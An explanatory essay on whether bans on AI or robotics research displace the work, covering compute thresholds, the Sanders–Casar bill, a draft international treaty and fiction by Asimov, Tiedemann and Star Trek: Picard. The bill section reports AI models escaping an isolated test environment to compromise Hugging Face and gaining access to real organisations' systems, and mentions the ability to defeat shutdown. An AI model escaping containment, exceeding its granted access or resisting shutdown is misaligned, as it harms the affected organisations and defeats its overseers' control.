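# Banning a line of AI or robotics research, and whether the work moves elsewhere

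## What does it mean to outlaw research, and where can the banned work go?

A research ban makes it illegal to do a kind of research, even if the money is private and nothing is ever sold. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported bills in the United States and the United Kingdom that would ban parts of artificial intelligence (AI) research. The American bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would impose prison terms of up to 20 years and was in committee in November 2026.

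The standard objection to a ban is that it moves dangerous work instead of ending it. Displacement occurs when a ban causes the work to move to another place, actor or method. In novels set in the world of Isaac Asimov's robot stories, for example, Earth outlaws positronic robots, whose artificial brains obey the Three Laws of Robotics, and conspirators build hybrids of human and machine instead.

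### How an AI model comes into being

Engineers build a modern AI model by setting up a network with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, and running a program that adjusts them, rather than by writing out the model's behaviour line by line. To train a language model, the program has the network guess the next word in a stretch of text, compares the guess with the real word, adjusts the weights towards a better guess, and repeats this over trillions of words. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) put the number of weights at hundreds of billions to trillions in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which contains a draft treaty. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a worldwide halt.

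A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the total used in training is a measure of a model's scale. A common rule of thumb for estimating this total is to multiply the number of weights by the number of word-pieces in the training text, then by six. A model with 100 billion weights and 2 trillion word-pieces of text therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues estimate 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, and 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B.

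A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. The draft treaty would require approval and monitoring for training from 10²² FLOP and prohibit it above 10²⁴. The Sanders–Casar bill sets its threshold at 10²⁵, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, while U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill about testing, sets its threshold at 10²⁶. Repeating the training of DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120B would be illegal under the treaty but would fall below the thresholds in both American bills.

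Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, so the models it covers change. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that exceeds human ability across most cognitive tasks, but legal definitions differ. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, includes systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. The Standard describes the introduced House bill as covering AI that surpasses humans across most fields. A system that only matched human performance would therefore count as superintelligent under the summary's wording but not the newspaper's. Both also include AI capable of disempowering humanity, whatever its other abilities. The 2025 testing bill also mentions long-term autonomous operation, according to the bill-tracking website Congress Docket.

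### Bans, pauses and weaker restrictions

A moratorium, or pause, is a ban meant to end on a set date or when stated conditions are met. In *Germline genome editing*, a paper on heritable changes to human DNA, Kaan, Xafis and colleagues (2021) define it as the temporary suspension of an otherwise permitted activity and argue that an open-ended moratorium is a contradiction in terms. The Sanders–Casar bill would "permanently ban" superintelligence and "temporarily pause" advanced AI until a federal regulator has established safety rules, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders). If the regulator took ten years, the pause would last that long, so a moratorium with a demanding condition can be hard to tell from a permanent ban while it lasts.

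Refusing public money is a much weaker step than a ban. In 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for embryonic stem-cell research to existing cell lines, but privately funded laboratories could still lawfully make new ones. An export control restricts what may leave the country, not research at home. One example is the *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. Congress whose full title refers to restrictions on "weaponizable" technology for high-risk actors.

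A ban on use forbids people to apply a technique, whether or not they may study it. Kaan and colleagues cite a survey of 18 countries that found they generally prohibit clinical use of germline editing, some with exceptions. Such bans can unintentionally block research too. In *Illegal Drugs Laws*, Nutt (2015) argues that for over 50 years, governments' attempts to prevent recreational drug use have effectively blocked research on many medically useful drugs.

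There is also a middle position between banning research and leaving it alone. Proposals for an AI treaty use "restricted research" to mean both work that nobody may do and work that may continue under monitoring. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests that today's leading AI companies could keep serving their existing models to customers while giving up research into more capable ones.

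### What the law names

The most direct way to draft a ban is to name the goal, here superintelligence. Officials cannot inspect a system that does not exist yet, so such a ban also needs a way to recognise work that is heading there. The Sanders–Casar bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any of six "precursor" traits, according to *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article in the libertarian magazine Reason. The first trait is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Since the sponsors say that today's models can already automate such research, the article concludes that the bill would outlaw AI that companies have already built. That seems a fair reading of the bill's wording, whatever the sponsors intended.

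A law can instead ban a particular method. The method currently proposed for a ban is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build better AI systems. Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026) reported in September on Representative Ro Khanna's proposal to ban it temporarily. Casar has also called for banning it, although Reason points out that his bill with Sanders uses the term once and never defines it.

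Inputs such as computation and chips are easier to count. Besides setting FLOP thresholds, the draft treaty would forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (a high-end Nvidia AI chip) outside monitored facilities. These limits become less effective as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take about 10²² in a little over four years, moving from the treaty's prohibited range to the edge of its unmonitored range. This is their main reason for wanting limits on research as well as on chips.

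A law can also restrict publication, as the United States does with nuclear research. This slows the spread of a result but doesn't stop anyone from finding it. Or a law can restrict products, such as drugs or AI services, and leave researchers free to work until someone tries to sell or release one.

### Where banned work can go

The most familiar place for banned work to go is abroad. Skene (2007) notes in *Undertaking Research in Other Countries* that countries rarely stop their nationals from doing research overseas that would be unlawful at home, or from bringing back the products, unless these pose a safety risk. Kaan and colleagues describe a "bottom-of-the-barrel" scenario in which researchers move to the places with the least oversight. A treaty reduces the number of such places, but states can refuse to join, and members can usually withdraw.

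American rules blocked mitochondrial replacement, which combines material from two women's eggs, so the New York fertility doctor John Zhang went to Mexico to use it. According to *Mitochondrial Replacement Techniques, Scientific Tourism, and the Global Politics of Science*, if the host country tightens its rules in response to such visits, local scientists who cannot afford to travel lose their own research.

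Arguments about AI tend to confuse work that a ban pushes abroad with work that foreign rivals were already doing. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reported that in November 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build AI first. Scher and colleagues, who want a halt, accept part of this. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. But that company would mostly be doing work it would have done anyway. The United States would lose its lead, which may be reason enough to oppose a pause. The pause would displace work only to the extent that it led the Chinese company to speed up, for instance by hiring researchers who had lost their jobs because of it.

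Researchers can also stay in the country and continue in secret. How easily depends largely on the equipment they need. Scher cites a finding that around half of the algorithmic innovations in the AI models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide, which would have cost roughly $250,000 in 2025. He judges clusters of that size "effectively undetectable". But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, which need far more hardware and are harder to conceal.

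A secret state programme has fewer of these difficulties. Scher's example is a hidden Manhattan Project for superintelligence, with tight security and data centres that inspectors do not know about. The government running it may have signed the ban. Unlike a rogue academic, who has to hide from the police, a state programme can count on their protection and pay for full-scale experiments.

The last route is to stay within the law by switching to a near-substitute, a method that serves the same end as the banned one but falls outside the legal definition. Established laboratories seem the most likely to do this, since Scher expects them to generally obey the law and much of their legitimate work may resemble what the ban covers. Scher and colleagues worry in particular about alternatives to deep learning, the present technique of training large networks, because these might need so much less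 computation that a limit on chips would miss them. The treaty could widen its research restrictions in response, but a broad definition also catches work that few people wanted to stop, as Reason's complaint about the Sanders–Casar bill shows.

A ban can also stop the work, an outcome that objectors often omit. Scher expects most of it to stop, arguing that people and companies usually obey the law and that investors leave a field that has become a legal risk. He guesses informally that an international agreement would reduce effort on frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. He calls the figure speculative and says that it depends on credible enforcement. Scher also supports the agreement, and his estimate does not apply to a ban in one country.

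Nutt's account of drug laws is better evidence, because he is criticizing them. He thinks they failed to stop recreational use but held back medical research for half a century. If he is right, the laws restrained scientists far more than recreational users, presumably because a scientist needs an employer, a funder and a journal, any of which can refuse to support illegal work. *Law, ethics, and the human right to science* treats the belief that technology has an unstoppable momentum as a stereotype and asks how much evidence there is for it.

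A ban may stop some research it was not meant to cover. Kaan and colleagues warn that broad rules could discourage useful research in neighbouring fields through paperwork and fear of guilt by association.

### Why displacement is hard to measure

The leakage rate is the share of the work stopped by a ban that reappears elsewhere. As a formula:

leakage rate = (E₁ − E₀) / S

Here E₁ is the amount of work done elsewhere under the ban, E₀ is the amount that would have been done elsewhere without it, and S is the amount the ban stopped. Nobody observes E₀. Nobody fully observes S, because it depends on how much work the banned researchers would otherwise have done.

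Public project counts alone can't show how much banned research moved abroad, because that depends on how the home and foreign fields would have changed without the ban. Suppose a country bans a field in which it has 100 projects, and over the next five years the number abroad rises from 50 to 80. If the number abroad would otherwise have stayed at 50, then 30 of the 100 projects moved, a leakage rate of 30%. If it would have grown to 70 anyway, the rate is 10%, and if it would have shrunk to 40, the rate is 40%. Each of these rates halves if the home field would have doubled to 200 projects.

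Secrecy affects E₁ because known violations are mostly those that somebody exposed or that the violators announced themselves, as Scher expects some ideologically motivated researchers to do. A record with no violations could mean that everybody obeyed the ban or that the violators hid their work well. Near-substitutes are also hard to count, because someone has to judge whether the new method is the old work under another name or research that would have happened anyway.

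Researchers can partly measure a ban's effect by comparing a country that banned the work with similar countries that did not, using the second group to estimate what would have happened without the ban. This is feasible for published medical science, where papers and job moves can be traced, but of little use for a covert weapons programme.

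## What happens in the novels where Earth bans positronic robots?

Mark W. Tiedemann, an American science-fiction author, wrote the novels in which conspirators turn infants into cyborgs. He wrote them after Asimov's death as part of a licensed series. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Tiedemann, Mark W*, his three contributions are *Mirage* (2000), *Chimera* (2001) and *Aurora* (2002). Their plots depend on laws and prejudices that Asimov had invented decades earlier.

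### Asimov's Earth and the Three Laws

In *I, Robot* (1950), a collection of Asimov's early robot stories, the robot psychologist Susan Calvin recalls that trade unions came to oppose robots competing for human jobs, and that some religious groups objected for reasons she considers superstitious. Between 2003 and 2007, most governments banned the use of robots on Earth except for scientific research. Research on robots remained legal, and the main manufacturer, U.S. Robots, kept designing new models and sold them for work in space.

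Asimov changed the details of the ban from story to story. In *The Caves of Steel* (1954), set in a much later century, robots work on Earth's farms and in its mines, but city-dwellers nearly riot when a shop employs robots as clerks.

The manufacturer answers such fears with the Three Laws. The First Law forbids a robot from injuring a human being or, through inaction, letting one come to harm. The Second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third requires it to protect itself unless this conflicts with the other two.

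Engineers build the Laws into the positronic brain, where they act like forces of different strengths. In "Runaround" (1942), a man on Mercury casually orders a robot to fetch selenium from a pool. The area near the pool is dangerous, and this expensive model has an unusually strong Third Law, which makes it protect itself. At a certain distance the weak order and the strong Third Law cancel out, so the robot runs in circles until a man deliberately puts himself in danger and the First Law overrides everything else. A robot that cannot prevent harm to a human may break down altogether. In *Chimera*, a robot locks up while trying to save a group of passengers, according to the review *Asimov’s Chimera by Mark W. Tidemann*.

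Manufacturers can build robots with weaker Laws. In Asimov's "Little Lost Robot" (1947), a government project in space secretly uses robots whose First Law forbids harming humans but doesn't require preventing harm, because ordinary robots kept pulling staff away from brief exposure to radiation.

Asimov also wrote a version of the displacement objection. In "That Thou Art Mindful of Him" (1974), U.S. Robots wants to sell on Earth again and asks two advanced robots how to overcome public hostility. They suggest robot birds and insects with brains too simple to need the Three Laws. The company agrees, so the restriction on robots with safeguards leads it to make machines without them. Nobody breaks the law or hides anything, so these machines are closer to an ordinary commercial near-substitute than anything in Tiedemann's trilogy.

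### Why a cyborg would escape the Laws

A cyborg combines a living body with machinery. Engineers design artificial brains, so they can build the Three Laws into them. But a human brain grows, and the person may or may not learn to behave decently. If a surgeon gives that person a machine's body, the resulting cyborg can be as strong as a robot without being restrained by the Laws. It may also gain power over real robots, because if they take it for a human, the First Law makes them protect it and the Second makes them obey it.

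Tiedemann's cyborgs are harder to classify than the human brain in a metal body that appeared in an earlier novel in the shared series. *Asimov’s Aurora by Mark W. Tidemann*, a review, describes them as genetically altered people with organic and positronic parts grown together. A robot that meets one has to decide whether it is human before it can tell what the Laws require. A prosecutor on Earth would have a similar difficulty, since the cyborg contains the banned technology but is not obviously a robot.

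### The plot of the trilogy

By the time of the novels, humanity has split into three groups. People on Earth live in enclosed cities and outlaw positronic robots. The Spacers, whose ancestors colonised fifty worlds centuries earlier, depend on robots, which outnumber people by 20 to 1 on the planet Aurora. The Settlers left Earth more recently and mostly do without robots.

Tiedemann's *Mirage* opens with a Spacer delegation arriving on Earth to negotiate the repeal of the anti-robot laws. Senator Clar Eliton of Earth and Ambassador Galiel Humadros of Aurora both favour bringing robots back. Assassins attack the delegates, and the robots guarding them fail to stop the massacre. One of the robots is Bogard, an experimental bodyguard built by roboticist Derec Avery. Avery investigates with Ariel Burgess, an Auroran diplomat, and Mia Daventri, a security agent who survived the attack. They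 uncover a conspiracy of business and political interests.

Earth's ban evidently has exceptions. John Loyd, who reviewed *Mirage* on Goodreads, notes that a positronic brain runs the building where the massacre happens, and that Avery's company has a contract to deal with any problems in it. After the attack, Earth's security service shuts the company out. Bogard's design is also less cautious than that of Asimov's usual robots. Another Goodreads reviewer complains that Bogard can "forget" an action that breaks the Laws, where a normal robot would shut down. The trilogy's hero therefore loosened a safeguard himself while working openly in his profession.

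*Chimera* begins with the kidnapping of twenty babies from a hospice. Twenty-five years later, Nyom Looms, the daughter of a wealthy industrialist, is smuggling emigrants from Earth to the Settler colony Nova Levis. Her ship reaches an orbital station with every human aboard dead. Coren Lanra, her father's head of security, traces the deaths back to the kidnappings with help from Avery and Burgess. The investigators eventually expose what Tiedemann's page on *Aurora* calls "a vast plot to create cyborgs from terminally-handicapped human infants".

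In *Aurora*, the Spacer government recalls Burgess and Avery from Earth. Their own people accuse them of undermining the negotiations, and they then become murder suspects. On Earth, Lanra investigates the death of Nyom's father, who seems to have been killed by something non-human. According to the jacket text reproduced in *Asimov's Aurora*, Lanra suspects a cyborg named Gamelin. The story ends on Nova Levis, which is now under a blockade that smugglers regularly get through.

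In *Have Robot, Will Travel* (2004), a sequel by Alexander C. Irvine, Avery and Burgess have lost their jobs and their freedom despite exposing the conspiracy, and are living in exile on Nova Levis, according to the publisher's synopsis at Blackwell's.

### Does the plot blame the ban for the cyborgs?

Neither the publisher's descriptions nor the reviews present Earth's ban on robots as the reason conspirators build cyborgs. That connection is a reader's inference. In a review of *Chimera*, Switzer (2024) describes the cyborgs as the result of an experiment. He also quotes a line from the novel about the ban having outlasted every other policy in Earth's history, but he does not connect the two. In SFFWorld's *Interview with Mark Tiedemann*, Tiedemann discusses the flexibility of the Three Laws and his research into disease and public health for *Aurora*, and describes Asimov's robot stories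 as dialogues about intelligence and the limits of design. He does not mention the ban or the cyborgs.

The order of events fits the inference, because if the ban really has lasted longer than any other, it was presumably in force when the babies disappeared. But the timing doesn't show that the ban caused the crime. The cyborgs are displaced robot research only if somebody wanted them for a purpose that legal robots would have served. A robot that obeys the Three Laws is no use to someone who wants a killer, so that person would have a reason to build Gamelin even if robots were legal on Earth.

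The conspirators are also poor examples of people looking for a loophole. Kidnapping infants is presumably a serious crime on Earth whatever the law on robots, and anyone prepared to do it could have built illegal robots instead. The cyborgs also seem to be unwelcome where robots are legal, since their discovery causes a backlash on Aurora too, according to the review of *Aurora*.

Readers have drawn different lessons from the books. In March 2026, one reader on Goodreads called *Chimera* a good example of where AI could lead "if not controlled", which is closer to an argument for a ban than against one. Another complained that the novel's premise contradicts Asimov, who opposed the idea that people should fear robots.

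The trilogy better supports a different complaint about prohibition, that people who profit from a ban will defend it. In Loyd's account of the opening of *Mirage*, powerful people sabotage the conference because a treaty would reduce their black-market profits. If he is right, they kill to keep a ban that has made them rich. The economist Bruce Yandle described a milder form of this in 1983 as "bootleggers and Baptists," in which preachers support a ban on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons and bootleggers support it because it closes their legal competitors. The motive in the novel is not entirely settled. A second reader thinks the conspirators fear an influx of robots, and a third complains that the novel never makes clear exactly who was responsible.

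### The ban in *Star Trek: Picard*

The first season of the television series *Star Trek: Picard* (2020) explicitly links prohibition to secret research. In 2385, artificial workers at a shipyard on Mars kill more than 90,000 people and destroy a fleet being built to evacuate the Romulans, whose sun is about to explode. The Federation, the interstellar government that includes Earth, responds by banning synthetic life.

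At the Daystrom Institute, the Federation's leading centre for the field, the cyberneticist Agnes Jurati may continue only theoretical work. Her former colleague Bruce Maddox disappears and helps found a hidden colony on the remote planet Coppelius, where he and another scientist, Altan Soong, build androids that can pass for human. Maddox also borrows money from a criminal dealer, who later tries to sell him to his enemies. His case fits the definition of displacement well, because the audience knows what he did before the ban and why he left.

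A secret Romulan group, the Zhat Vash, had caused the apparent rebellion of the workers on Mars by sabotaging them. One of its agents had become head of the Federation fleet's security branch. The group wanted the ban because it believed advanced artificial life would end all other life. The Federation lifts the ban when the truth comes out.

The season also shows the androids as a threat. Facing an attack by the Romulans, some of the androids on Coppelius start to summon a far more powerful artificial civilisation that would wipe out organic life. Soji, one of Maddox's androids, stops the signal at the last moment. The saboteurs lied about Mars but were right that artificial life could become extremely dangerous, although their own persecution of the androids nearly caused the disaster. A supporter of the ban could reasonably say that it was meant to prevent colonies like Maddox's, while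 an opponent could answer that a lawful, supervised laboratory would not have been hiding from a hostile fleet.

### Claims that real cases can test

The novels and the series suggest several general claims about bans, including that prohibited work moves to places with weaker government. *Picard* shows this directly, while Tiedemann's blockaded colony only hints at it. To test the claim, a researcher would need to know where the work happened before and after a ban, and how closely anyone supervised it in each place. Zhang's trip to Mexico for mitochondrial replacement is one case, but showing a pattern would take many. Moves to countries with equal or stricter oversight would count against the claim, even if a lot of work moved.

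The cyborgs and the robot birds suggest that bans favour methods without safeguards. This would apply to a real case only if researchers switched methods because of the law and the new method lacked a protection that the old one had. The second condition is easy to overlook because the Three Laws make Asimov's robots so much safer than most things that governments prohibit. Engineers have nothing comparable for today's AI models, because training does not install rules that a model cannot break. Switching from these models to another kind of AI might still be dangerous, but researchers would not be giving up anything like the First Law.

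A ban may also remove the most careful people from a field, because they are the most likely to obey it. Suppose a field has 90 careful researchers and 10 reckless ones, and a ban stops 85 of the careful ones and 2 of the reckless ones. That leaves 5 careful researchers and 8 reckless ones, so the reckless share rises from 10% to about 62% even though the number of reckless researchers falls. Evidence that the remaining researchers are less careful on average would therefore not show that the field had become more dangerous overall.

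The fiction gives this claim mixed support. Maddox is one of the best scientists in his field, and the ban removes him from supervision without stopping his work. Avery and Burgess lose their positions after exposing a conspiracy, so the ban is at most an indirect cause. The exclusion of Avery's company after the massacre is perhaps the most useful example, because it keeps out the people who understand the building's positronic brain just when investigators need to know why it failed. A real ban could do similar damage if the experts who left were the ones who could recognise a violation.

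Finally, lawmakers may ban a technology because they misunderstand what went wrong. In *Picard* they blame the machines for an attack that saboteurs caused. In *Mirage* people planned the killings, but the robot guards' failure could easily strengthen support for a ban already in force. Researchers can test this claim by comparing the reasons lawmakers gave at the time with what investigators found later. Whether the work moves elsewhere is a separate question, since a ban based on a mistake might still stop all of it. Such a ban may also still be wise, as the near-disaster on Coppelius shows.

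### What fiction cannot show

The cyborgs in Tiedemann's novels and Maddox's success in *Picard* were plot choices, so they aren't evidence of how often bans have such results. Nobody can calculate a leakage rate for Tiedemann's Earth either, because there is no way to find out how many cyborgs it would have had if robots had been legal.

A mystery plot also favours a failed ban, because Avery and Lanra would have nothing to investigate if everyone obeyed it. Authors can write a successful ban when that suits the story. In Frank Herbert's *Dune* (1965), a ban on thinking machines has lasted for thousands of years, and people called Mentats train their minds to do the work of computers. Neither Herbert's novel nor Tiedemann's is good evidence of whether real bans work.

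An author's sympathies matter too. According to SF Encyclopedia, Tiedemann's own Secantis novels contrast a rigid, hierarchical society that forbids genetic engineering with a freer one that welcomes aliens and human diversity. A writer drawn to that contrast seems unlikely to invent a ban that works well.

In his 2007 essay "The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence", Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute where Scher works, criticised the use of such stories as evidence. He argued that a vivid story can make an outcome feel likely even though the writer has observed nothing, and that people then start reasoning from that outcome even if they know it is invented. He mainly objected to using films such as *The Terminator* to predict what AI will do, but the same criticism applies to using Gamelin to predict what a ban on AI research would do.

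## Which AI research would current proposals prohibit?

Lawmakers and researchers have drafted much more detailed bans than those in the novels. The drafts differ mainly in how early they would stop the work. The bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar covers very large models and systems with dangerous abilities. The draft treaty from Scher and colleagues would also restrict research that one person could do on a few chips.

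### The Sanders–Casar bill

Sanders and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026, after a series of accidents at AI companies. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* reports that models OpenAI was testing had broken out of an isolated environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It also reports that Anthropic's Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations during tests. Sanders's office said the major AI companies had promised to halt if their technology became too difficult to operate safely, and accused them of doing nothing to back up the promise.

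Sanders introduced the Senate version, S. 5493, on 23 September, and Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day. The definition of superintelligence seems to have changed between the announcement and the introduction. The early summary from Sanders and Casar used the "match or exceed" wording, which also covered AI that somebody could easily modify to reach that level. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports a narrower definition from the bill's text, which requires a system to beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. The sponsors' press release on introduction, reprinted as Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, also refers to AI that "exceeds" humans across most domains. Press accounts therefore probably conflict because some describe the early summary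 and others describe the later bill.

A model that did at least as well as people on 70 out of 100 kinds of mental work, but better than them on only 40, would count as superintelligence under the early summary but not under the bill's first test. It could still fall under the second test if it were able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

The temporary pause depends on a system's size, not its ability. The Standard reports that nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a system at or above the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP during the pause. (Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further to change how it behaves.) Companies also could not deploy covered systems they had not yet released. The European Union's AI Act uses the same threshold to trigger duties such as testing and incident reporting. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates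 that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. The pause would therefore stop companies from training models of a size they have been building for more than three years.

If a company discovered that a released model helped people make weapons, it would usually retrain the model. The pause as The Standard describes it would forbid that, because it bars modification. A sensible final law would make an exception for such repairs.

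According to Stan, the pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Requiring full staffing gives the executive branch a lot of control over how long the pause lasts, since a later president who disliked the law could leave posts empty. The head of the department would also adjust the 10²⁵ threshold every year, and could lower it as training became more efficient or, presumably, raise it to let the industry carry on.

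The department would have cabinet rank, and scientists would advise it. Its staff would monitor frontier systems throughout their existence and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to defeat a shutdown command. They would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. This duty assumes that somebody might break the ban and build one, and that officials could still destroy it.

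The Standard reports that the fines and the 20-year maximum prison term apply to individuals who "recklessly" break certain provisions. Other offenders could be barred from the AI industry for ten years. In American criminal law, a person is generally reckless if they knowingly disregard a serious risk, so an engineer whose model turned out to be far more capable than anyone had reason to expect might escape prison. Such surprises could easily happen, because developers learn much of what a model can do only by testing it after training. The sponsors compare the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

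Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk describes as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business. For a large AI company, that would be a far greater loss than almost any fine. The ten-year ban on individuals may work less well, because it gives offenders who want to stay in the field a reason to leave the country.

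The bill relies mostly on diplomacy to address foreign development. It would commit the United States to seeking international agreements, coordinating with allies and using measures such as export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world. It would not imprison foreign researchers for work they do in their own countries. The sponsors' release does not mention Americans who move abroad to continue banned work. American courts presume that a statute applies only inside the country unless Congress clearly provides otherwise, so whether the ban covered these researchers would depend largely on the final law's wording.

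In December 2026 both versions of the bill were still in committee. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) had described it as unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Some employees of leading AI companies endorsed it, however, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games."

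Bills that have not passed expire when a Congress ends, and the current one ends in early January 2027. Sanders intends to reintroduce his bill when the new Congress convenes that month, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an original House sponsor, has urged Democrats to put it at the top of their agenda from the first day. The sponsors could change the definitions again before reintroducing it.

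### The draft international agreement

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues published their draft treaty, designed for a coalition led by the United States and China. Its restrictions would last until AI development could proceed without the risk of catastrophe. No government has adopted the treaty, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist.

The treaty's limits on training are far stricter than the American bill's. It would cap training at 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the bill's threshold. It would also set a separate cap of 10²³ FLOP on post-training, the further training that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. Companies could still run many of their existing models. Governments would track the production of new chips so that nobody could secretly stockpile more than the 16 H100s allowed outside monitored facilities.

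The chip limit and the training limits fit together reasonably well. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision usually used for training, and a large training run typically achieves perhaps 40% of that. Sixteen H100s, the largest unmonitored cluster, would therefore produce about 5.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP a day. They would reach 10²² FLOP, where the treaty requires approval, in about 18 days, but would take five years to reach the prohibited level of 10²⁴. Someone evading the treaty would need many such clusters or a much better training method to get there sooner.

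The treaty also restricts research because of that second possibility. It covers research into better methods for creating frontier models, whether they improve ability or efficiency. It also covers ways of training a model across many scattered computers or on consumer hardware, which would make the chip limits harder to enforce, and improvements in the design and manufacture of AI chips.

A technical body set up under the treaty would sort restricted research into two classes. Controlled research could continue if the host country's government monitored and reported on it. Banned research would be illegal everywhere in the coalition. The body could revise the classes as the field changed, which is useful because nobody can list in advance every idea that might turn out to be dangerous. But a revision could also make a project that began lawfully a crime, so a fair version of the treaty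 would give researchers time to stop.

The treaty would not exempt all safety research, but it would let the technical body make exceptions to the training limits for purposes such as safety evaluations. Work that only examines an existing model, such as tracing how it reaches an answer, would probably remain legal because it does not make the model more capable. Other safety work is harder to separate from ordinary development. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI systems on people's judgements of their behaviour, partly as a step towards safer AI. OpenAI later used a version of this method to make ChatGPT, which helped turn language models into a mass-market product. Banning the method in 2017 would have slowed both the safety work and the product, while exempting everything described as safety research would have allowed both.

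Treaty members would start by imposing trade restrictions and sanctions on countries that refuse to join. If credible evidence showed that a country was trying to build superintelligence, members could also sabotage its computers, seize its chips or, as a last resort, destroy the hardware with military force. The same measures could apply to a member that broke the agreement. Scher and colleagues justify this as self-defence, arguing that a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone.

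The case for using force follows if one accepts the proposal's estimate of the danger. But treaty members would have to act on intelligence about what a data centre was for, and a mistake could start a war over a harmless project. The threat of force is also implausible against a country with nuclear weapons, which is one reason the treaty depends so heavily on the United States and China joining at the start. The threat could prevent some research from moving elsewhere, since a small country would hesitate to host banned laboratories. It could also lead a determined government to put its data centre underground.

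### The British bill and the 2025 statement

Few frontier developers are based in the United Kingdom, so the British bill that Perrigo reported would matter most for Google DeepMind, whose headquarters are in London. DeepMind's American parent company already has laboratories in other countries and could therefore move staff and projects more easily than a purely British company.

The public campaign for a ban goes back at least to October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, published its Statement on Superintelligence. Signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and controllable. According to press coverage listed in the encyclopedia article *Superintelligence ban*, they included Prince Harry and his wife Meghan as well as Steve Bannon,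 Donald Trump's former chief strategist.

The statement asks for a moratorium and sets conditions for lifting it, whereas the Sanders–Casar bill would ban superintelligence permanently. The statement also describes superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, which is a much higher bar than outperforming them at most tasks. A person could therefore support the statement and still think the bill goes too far.

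Earlier in 2026 Sanders also proposed halting construction of AI data centres. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary of that bill, cites warnings from Elon Musk and Amodei, who predicted that half of entry-level office jobs could disappear within one to five years. The bill would make large-scale research harder by limiting the supply of computers, but it would not prohibit any research.

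### Objections and replies

The Trump administration opposes mandatory controls in general. The Standard reports that Executive Order 14409 rejects "overly burdensome" regulation and rules out compulsory licensing before companies release new models, though it includes some national security measures. In June 2026 Trump signed an order creating a voluntary process for companies to share frontier models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The bill's charters are close to the compulsory licensing that the administration has ruled out, so the two sides disagree about how to regulate as well as where to set a threshold.

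Critics of the bill argue that slowing American development would make the country less competitive. According to TechRadar, without an enforceable international agreement, companies elsewhere might continue with technology that had become illegal in the United States. In remarks published as Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, Casar replies that the United States should pursue international agreements as it did during the Cold War. He thinks there is still time.

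The bill's timetable weakens this reply, because the pause would begin at once, while an agreement with China could take years and might never come. Casar could answer that a country has a stronger case for asking others to stop once it has stopped itself. Scher and colleagues avoid the problem by having the main rivals accept the limits together, but their treaty cannot start until those rivals agree. How much foreign companies would benefit from an American pause depends on evidence about the race with China, which needs to be examined separately.

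I think the complaint about vague definitions is stronger against the bill's permanent ban than against the pause.

 

Regulators can count computing operations, at least roughly, but to ban superintelligence they would have to define what it means for a machine to exceed human performance. They would have to choose which people to compare it with, which tasks to include and how many tasks count as "most". If a model beat the average professional on 60 of 100 tasks but the best specialist on only 15, it would qualify as a superintelligence under the first comparison but fall far short under the second.

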